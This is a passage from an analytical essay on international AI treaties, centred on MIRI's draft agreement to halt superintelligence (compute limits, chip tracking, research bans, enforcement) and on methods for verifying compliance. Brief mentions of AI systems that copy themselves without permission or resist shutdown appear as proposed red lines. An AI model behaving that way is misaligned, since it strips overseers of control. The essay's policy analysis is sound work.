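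Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance more systematically. They examined the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, on matters such as outside testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. They set specific criteria for each commitment and scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. On the commitment to protect model weights (a trained model's parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

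These scores measure what companies disclosed, so the zeros do not prove that 11 companies broke their pledges. A company might guard its weights well while saying little about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. But nobody outside those companies, including a rival deciding whether to hold back, could tell whether they had kept their pledges.

Governments have not made firmer promises since Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, but the United States joined China and others in a statement after the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations supported it. The statement contained no binding commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as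 cooperation on research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the commitments were perhaps not very substantial but welcomed that governments had made any. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

A smaller group signed a more detailed text in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, among them Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which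 would make companies easier to compare.

The Paris Declaration is closer in content to a treaty than its predecessors were, but it sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. It says developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US government has instead relied on a voluntary accord with its own companies.

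Pledges have still given legislators a draft to work from. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks similar to those that companies promised in Seoul. Anthropic supported that kind of transparency law in 2025. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now thinks transparency is no longer enough. He wants binding rules, with independent tests before release and a power to ground systems that fail, as regulators do with aircraft. A national law could impose such rules, so his change of mind supports binding regulation in general more than it supports a treaty.

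### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the best-known recent appeal for an international agreement, on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning bans on certain AI behaviours and uses, and to have the agreement in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. More than 50 organisations also supported the call.

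eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that the call covered both the behaviour of AI systems and human uses of them. The campaign's examples of behaviour included a system that copies itself without permission and one that people cannot shut down. Its examples of use included mass surveillance and giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons. The organisers offered these as possibilities and left the choice to governments, which made the call easier to sign. It also left the hardest negotiation for later. A ban on AI in nuclear command concerns a handful of states and a known system. A ban on self-copying would need an agreed test for a capability that developers might discover only after training.

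A political agreement with real enforcement could also have met the call's demand, but by early December 2026 governments had reached neither that nor a treaty. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and for work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

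Semafor had doubted from the start that the United States and China would slow down to adopt red lines. Donald Trump confirmed this for the United States in September 2026, when he told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he called "super intelligence". A single red line might have a better chance. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

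### Would a treaty do more harm than good?

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and many critics think a lasting legal commitment needs stronger evidence. One reply is to make a treaty's strictest duties depend on test results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. Supporters and sceptics could both accept such audits, since the results would show whose view was more accurate. This reply is weaker for an immediate ban, which would have to start before the evidence was available.

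A related complaint is that nobody can say what an AI treaty would prohibit. *What Exactly Would an International AI Treaty Say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds that nuclear agreements dealt with the danger in parts. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, only kept nuclear tests and waste off one continent. The essay compares many current AI proposals to that treaty because they would do nothing to stop future systems from causing a global catastrophe. A first AI treaty could therefore be easy to write if its scope were narrow, but it might then achieve little.

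The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but argues that the safety movement's proposals cannot meaningfully reduce them. In the model, that is correct for any agreement that does not shorten the detection lag or make cheating less profitable, and for any agreement that a leading developer's country does not join.

Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025) proposes tiers of obligations, a global observatory to follow the technology, and separate annexes for different sectors, which are easier to revise than a treaty's main text. Even so, diplomats who meet once a year would struggle to keep up with models that change every few months, and they might need to let a technical body adjust numerical thresholds between meetings. Voluntary pledges have the advantage that a company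 can update them in an afternoon, though it can also weaken them just as fast.

The benefits lost under a treaty depend mostly on how much it forbids. Rules on testing would delay some products, while a halt to frontier training could postpone new medicines and scientific discoveries. When Amodei warned the Security Council about loss of control, he also described a newly found molecular machine that might be useful in gene therapy. Trump wants the United States to encourage AI and "not rein it in". Supporters reply that a narrow treaty would leave existing systems and most research alone. They have good reason to keep it narrow, because lost benefits also weaken the incentive to comply. If the value of mutual restraint in the model falls from 3 to 2, cooperation survives a detection lag of only two rounds instead of six.

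Large companies might welcome a treaty because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The Toda Peace Institute considers Amodei's support for regulation significant because Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in avoiding it. A sceptic could answer that a leading company may gain more from a closed market than it loses from inspections. A high compute threshold would partly address this concern, because start-ups that cannot afford very large training runs would fall below it. It would not help developers that publish their model weights. They cannot withdraw a model later, so a duty to shut down unsafe systems would be hardest on them. Countries without leading companies have a similar worry, because a cap on training could keep them behind. A strict cap would also be difficult to reconcile with Macron's wish for every region to have its own computing power and language models.

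### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers doubt that AI needs its own treaty. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) accepts that international governance may be desirable but questions whether international law is the right tool for it. In January 2024 Talita Dias and Rashmin Sagoo argued on Just Security that much of the necessary law already exists, because most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice, for example, has held that the ban on the use of force applies to every kind of weapon. By the same reasoning, a state that used AI to attack another's power grid would break international law even without an AI treaty.

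Existing law may also cover what private developers do. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. Dias wrote on Just Security in October 2025 that international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. If so, a government that ignored clear evidence of a dangerous project could be responsible for failing to act, even though the company's conduct was not the state's.

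In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. A week after their article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Such warnings also matter under existing law, because the duty to take care depends on what a government knew or should have known. A government can less easily plead ignorance when the heads of its own companies have described the danger in public.

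During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process to develop the law without waiting for a treaty. It set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Koh explained that the lawyers went ahead themselves because other groups' work on such norms had reached a stalemate. Harvard Law School's *Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI* reports that more than 100 leading specialists signed each Oxford Process statement, and that the group planned to take up AI. A similar statement on AI could appear within months and might influence courts and governments.

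A statement of existing law could not supply the details needed in a race. A duty to take care does not set the amount of compute that triggers an audit or give a foreign inspector the right to enter a data centre. Two governments could both accept the duty in good faith and still disagree about whether a particular training run breached it. Without an agreed way to settle this, each would have to guess what the other was doing, possibly for more than six rounds.

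## What would a treaty to halt superintelligence contain?

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI expects that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic for humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues (2026) published a shorter conference version in July 2026. The team calls its numbers best guesses and expects governments to divide the provisions among several agreements.

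### The central promise

Under Article I, each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The second duty makes governments responsible for private developers. The wording follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-armed states promise not to transfer their weapons or help others to make them. The MIRI draft goes further by also requiring parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty. The rationale is that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so even a few exceptions would be unacceptable.

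The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is far narrower than the US administration's use of "super intelligence" for all AI, but nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition. Article II therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a very large translation model would breach the treaty whatever it intended, and inspectors would only have to measure the size of the training run.

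### The compute limits

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The new agency could grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

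*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but settled for limiting compute because developers can calculate it before training. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that much compute, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used about 38 times as much. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models, partly because the weights of many were already public, but new general-purpose models would have to be smaller than the ones already in use.

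MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires. It proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, betting that this would not be enough with the methods and data available when the agreement began. MIRI argues for caution because setting the limit too high could be irreversible, which supports a low limit but not 10²⁴ specifically.

To see what the limit means for chips, divide the size of a run by the speed of the hardware:

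training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Suppose, as before, that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand chips do 4 × 10¹⁷, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and chips running at 50% of their maximum speed instead of 40%.

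Anyone with a thousand unmonitored chips could therefore break the treaty within a month, while someone with 16 would need years. For this reason, the draft allows unmonitored chips only up to the combined capacity of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. At the speed assumed above, they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so small experiments would remain possible.

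Someone evading the treaty could combine many small groups of chips. Sixty-three groups of 16 make 1,008 chips, and if they worked together without losing speed, they would also reach the banned level in about a month. The draft's wording closes this loophole by counting chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even in different buildings.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

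Scher and colleagues put a number on the effect of better algorithms, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a model needs C FLOP today, then after t years an equally capable one needs:

C ÷ 3ᵗ

After four years, the compute needed would be divided by 81. A model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and our 16 chips could train it in 22 days instead of five years. A few months later, the training run would fall below the monitoring threshold. The real rate may be much faster. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would close in less than 14 months.

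The agency could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The authors doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. They conclude that a limit on compute will last only if research is limited too.

### Control of chips

Under Article V, parties would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their hardware, and large data centres would mostly stay where they are, but a small company might have to move its chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

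The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by MIRI's own timetable. In an appendix, MIRI expects governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but it allows two years for the smallest clusters. It also concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor groups of 16 chips. The delay would matter less at first than it seems, because most AI chips are in a small number of very large facilities.

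Under Article VI, the agency would track new chips from manufacture to installation, and production would stop wherever tracking was impossible. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the governing council's unanimous approval. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built factories and then left could go on producing chips for much longer. Article VII adds continuous checks on how declared chips are used, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

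### Limits on research

Article VIII would restrict four kinds of work: major improvements in training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. The agency would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored) or prohibited. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

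Each government would penalise violations at home. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and a few hundred may be critical. But they estimate that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and any of them might discover something useful.

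Critics can object that these rules would restrict ordinary science. A researcher who found a cheaper way to train a model on medical scans might find that it also worked for language models, and publishing it could then be a crime. The proposal cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not resolved whether that rule is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. AI techniques would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, since millions of people already know the basic ones.

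The paper accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defends a ban on the grounds that a cap on compute alone would fail. The calculation above supports that claim. It does not show that a research ban would work, because a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

A more awkward objection is that the ban could delay the end of the halt by slowing research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. This research often depends on training and studying capable models. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so a team with a new way to train safer models would have to get it listed before testing it at that scale. The exception for safety evaluations would help with some of this work. The rest would depend on how readily officials approved new techniques, and they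 would face more blame for approving a dangerous one than for blocking a useful one.

### Two governments in charge

Article III creates an Executive Council and a technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China. They would set policy, pay the regular budget and decide by consensus. The agency would track chips, review training runs, test new models and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency its director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

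An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposed a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected, that would make most decisions by majority vote. The current text gives more power to the two countries whose participation matters most. They are more likely to accept an agreement they control, and two governments can revise it faster than fifteen.

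However, each of them could also block action against itself. The earlier version let a majority of the council approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The current version requires consensus and does not exclude the suspected country from the decision. If American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in China, China could refuse the inspection. The United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the agency's data, which both countries would receive in full.

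Either government could also veto a reduction in the thresholds, even though a fixed threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The consensus rule, which Scher and colleagues see as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement, could therefore also allow it to weaken.

Other countries would have much less influence. An amendment would take effect once the council agreed on it, whether or not those countries accepted it. A Brazilian university planning a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, costing perhaps $50,000 at 2025 prices, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility. Many governments would find that requirement hard to accept under an agreement they had no vote in running.

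### Enforcement by force

A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

Article XII defines those actions, which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party could take them if it had credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the coalition, was trying to build superintelligence. The party would first have to try measures such as sanctions, unless time was short. Its actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it would have to explain them publicly and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use them to take territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The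 council would review each action, but the draft does not require its approval beforehand.

The obvious objection is that enforcing the treaty with strikes could start a war. The legal basis for such strikes is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to the strikes, and the Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict. The UN Security Council could authorise force, but only if Britain, France, Russia, the United States and China all voted in favour or abstained.

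The authors reply that governments that feared extinction would use force regardless of a treaty's terms, and that explicit rules would make the threat more credible and restrain its misuse. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes act this way, but the authors caution that precedent is evidence that such action is feasible, not that it succeeds.

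Their reply is most convincing for a small country with one large data centre, because the threat of losing it would lower the gain from cheating in the repeated game described earlier. If the United States or China struck a data centre in the other country, it would risk nuclear war, so neither could easily believe the other's threat. Their compliance would depend more on early detection and on a shared belief that superintelligence would be disastrous for both.

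### Countries that stay out or leave

The draft includes incentives for countries to join. Members could buy AI chips and use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, while non-members would normally be refused chips and the equipment to make them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of non-members' AI services so that their companies could not profit from avoiding the rules. It expects non-members' existing chips to matter less as they wear out and become obsolete.

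People are harder to control than chips, and MIRI acknowledges that a few leading researchers could disproportionately strengthen an outside project. The draft therefore bans citizens and companies of member states from assisting prohibited work abroad, and MIRI wants researchers who try to evade the rules to risk arrest. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research. In the worst case, better algorithms in an outside country could cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, though MIRI thinks this would take many years.

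Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status makes it difficult for it to sign a treaty alongside China. The paper points out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suggests a similar arrangement for chip inspections.

A party could leave the AI agreement on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain exposed to protective actions afterwards. These terms address the risk that a country builds up its industry inside the coalition and then leaves to race ahead. They would also make withdrawal almost unthinkable for a major AI power. If the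 United States left, it would have to dismantle much of its technology industry under the supervision of a council whose other founding member is China. A government in that position might prefer to break the treaty.

### What changed since the 2023 draft

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP predates the MIRI agreement. Miotti (2023) proposed the same figure in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while working at the AI company Conjecture.

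| | Miotti's draft (2023) | MIRI's draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban begins at | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the ban | No use or possession | Continued use; limits on further training |
| Research on better algorithms | No restriction; lower thresholds over time | Restricted or prohibited |
| International agency | Left to later negotiations | Created by the agreement |
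| Suspected violations | Investigation and reports to the UN Security Council | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Notice before withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months |

The later MIRI draft is more lenient toward existing AI but much stricter about future development. By 2025 a ban on possessing models above the limit would have been unenforceable, since people had already downloaded many of them. The tighter controls on chips and research respond to the ways a simple cap could fail. Miotti's earlier draft would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country had an AI industry. The MIRI draft has no rule on ratification or entry into force.

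### What would end the halt, and who would decide?

Miotti would let the future agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The MIRI agreement has no end date, and none of its articles sets a test for ending it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including years of success in solving alignment problems and an expert consensus that the methods work. The council would decide, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

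*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms-control and environmental agreements, from the 1922 limits on warships to the Paris climate agreement, and finds none that specifies what achievement would end the whole treaty. They mostly regulate what happens when one country wants to leave. Finke assumes a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO, and compares several ways of relaxing or ending it.

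| Basis for relaxing or ending the limit | Who would decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | All parties, by consent | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed expiry date | The parties, by voting on an extension | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Extraordinary events | Each country for itself | Others may dispute its reasons |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | Possibly a council of experts | Governments may weigh the risks differently |
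| A period without AI incidents | Whoever keeps the records | Someone could stage an incident, and limited AI may reveal little about unlimited AI |
| A joint global AI project | Its member governments | It needs exceptional cooperation and could become very powerful |

Finke gives most weight to whether a condition tracks the level of danger, and then to how much freedom it leaves governments. Progress in preparedness best meets the first criterion, but there is no agreed way to measure it yet. One possible measure is a fixed period in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In a trial that Finke describes, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

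Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken. If the notice period were 12 months, an outsider might catch up before members could lawfully respond.

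The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's text, the halt continues if they deadlock, which favours the more cautious government. Under Finke's, the agreement would presumably expire, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke's version would be easier to sign, but it would give less assurance to anyone who thinks the danger will last longer than five years.

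An indefinite halt has its own weakness because it must last a long time. If, for illustration, an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 86% chance of lasting five years (0.97⁵) but only a 40% chance of lasting thirty (0.97³⁰). If it collapsed after decades of secret research and improvements in chips, the race might restart from a more dangerous position.

Scher and colleagues answer that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could always shorten a long halt later. They reject the idea that AI systems could soon do the necessary safety research, because systems weak enough to be safe might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones might already be beyond control. People who believe AI can be both capable enough to help and controllable have good reason to prefer a shorter pause that allows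 supervised development.

### The costs the authors accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has several drawbacks. The world would lose beneficial AI abilities, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its technological lead. They estimate that lead at about six months over the nearest Chinese company and consider it too short to be a safe alternative to an agreement. Inspections could also leak trade and military secrets, even though the draft limits what inspectors may remove and allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

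They also accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise computing, monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This argument is less persuasive to readers who doubt that anyone is close to building such a system, because they would be accepting definite harm from surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

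The authors justify the treaty as a whole by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who accepts that figure could find all these drawbacks tolerable if the agreement worked. If the probability were much lower, the research controls and the provisions on force would be very hard to defend.

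### A path in stages

The authors do not expect governments to adopt the full text at once, and MIRI's *Summary* presents one plausible path to adoption in six stages. In the first, the United States and China would declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The fourth stage would be the full agreement. The last two would be spent solving the problems of safe superintelligence and then, if that succeeded, building it.

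The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came, since a warning before a large training run could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But they would leave development unrestricted while governments built trust, and delay would make the final agreement harder to design. The draft concentrates on training because of an assessment, made in August 2025, that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence just by running. It warns that more capable models would require controls on everyday use as well. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so a treaty negotiated today would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

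## Could compliance with limits on AI be verified?

To police a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are computing and whether anyone is doing prohibited research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND think tank, starts with declarations, in which owners of large numbers of chips would report what they have and how they use it. Inspectors would then check that the reports are accurate and complete.

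A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation that inspectors were least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about known data centres but only 40% of undeclared ones. The treaty's effective detection rate would be close to 40%. Using several independent methods to look for the same violation raises that rate. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5% (0.5³). Baker and colleagues therefore propose six overlapping layers: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

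### Where are the chips?

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main processor, but called this speculative. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose that inspectors track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored building. They think this would be enough with today's supply chain, because governments could halt production at a handful of sites if tracking failed.

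A registry would then list every chip's owner and location. Inspectors could check it by asking to see chips chosen at random. If a share f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips reveals the problem is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a registry are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is about the same whether the registry lists ten thousand chips or ten million. But sampling the registry can't detect chips that nobody registered.

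The existing stock of chips is therefore harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch's public catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of those would matter, because a thousand H100s could reach the amount of computation at which the MIRI draft bans training in about a month. The problem should shrink over time if governments track all new chips, because old ones wear out.

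Satellite images and electricity records can help find undeclared sites. One H100 uses about as much power as an average home, according to Scher, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. The largest sites also need unusual cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above a certain size but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also limited, because factories and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but obtaining electricity records usually requires its cooperation. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests, but neither method can rule out a deliberately hidden one.

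Site visits can settle questions that images leave open. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the registry, check a building's design during construction and install tamper-evident cameras. Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considered site inspections usable now. But inspectors must know where to go, and the host government must let them in.

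### What are the chips computing?

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the basic evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using them to estimate each customer's total computing from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran, the same calculation used for the size of a training run. Each provider sees only its own customers' accounts, so providers would have to share information. Billing records show how much computing a customer used but not its purpose, and they do not cover companies that use their own chips.

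*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking the content of a company's AI work without seeing its secrets. The system relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it lets the owner prove later that the file has not changed. During training, the operator would produce commitments for the code, data and successive versions of the model. It would later load the real files into a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected and secured. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results. They could also test whether the model complied with the treaty's rules. The data centre would release only the verdict from these checks.

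Repeating parts of the declared work does not show that the operator declared everything. Inspectors would also need to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and inspectors using power sensors can account for this total only to within 10%. About 30,000 chip-days might then go unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a training run at MIRI's limit.

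Baker and colleagues therefore think such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The same gap would be a thousandth of that limit. Lower limits need more precise instruments, which makes them harder to verify.

Chip features could give the most precise record. Some current chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack and colleagues think these features could allow verification to start quickly on some of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken hardware security made by leading companies. Repairing a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip, and Baker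 and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

New chips could instead contain a meter that counts operations. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100 chip's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype, and a meter would have to resist tampering by a government with full physical control of the chip.

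Engineers have begun testing simpler devices that sit outside the chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the firm's pilot system for repeating declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo makes such hardware, so it has an interest in the system's success. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a separate trial in which a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to an H200, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of all data entering and leaving a group of chips. Trials on single chips and racks are still far from a system that two rival governments would trust across millions of chips.

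### Is anyone doing prohibited research?

A research ban is harder to check because ideas leave little physical trace. Scher called this one of the weak points of MIRI's plan in the 2025 talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) later examined 28 possible methods for uncovering secret projects, monitoring declared organisations, checking research on declared chips and keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading.

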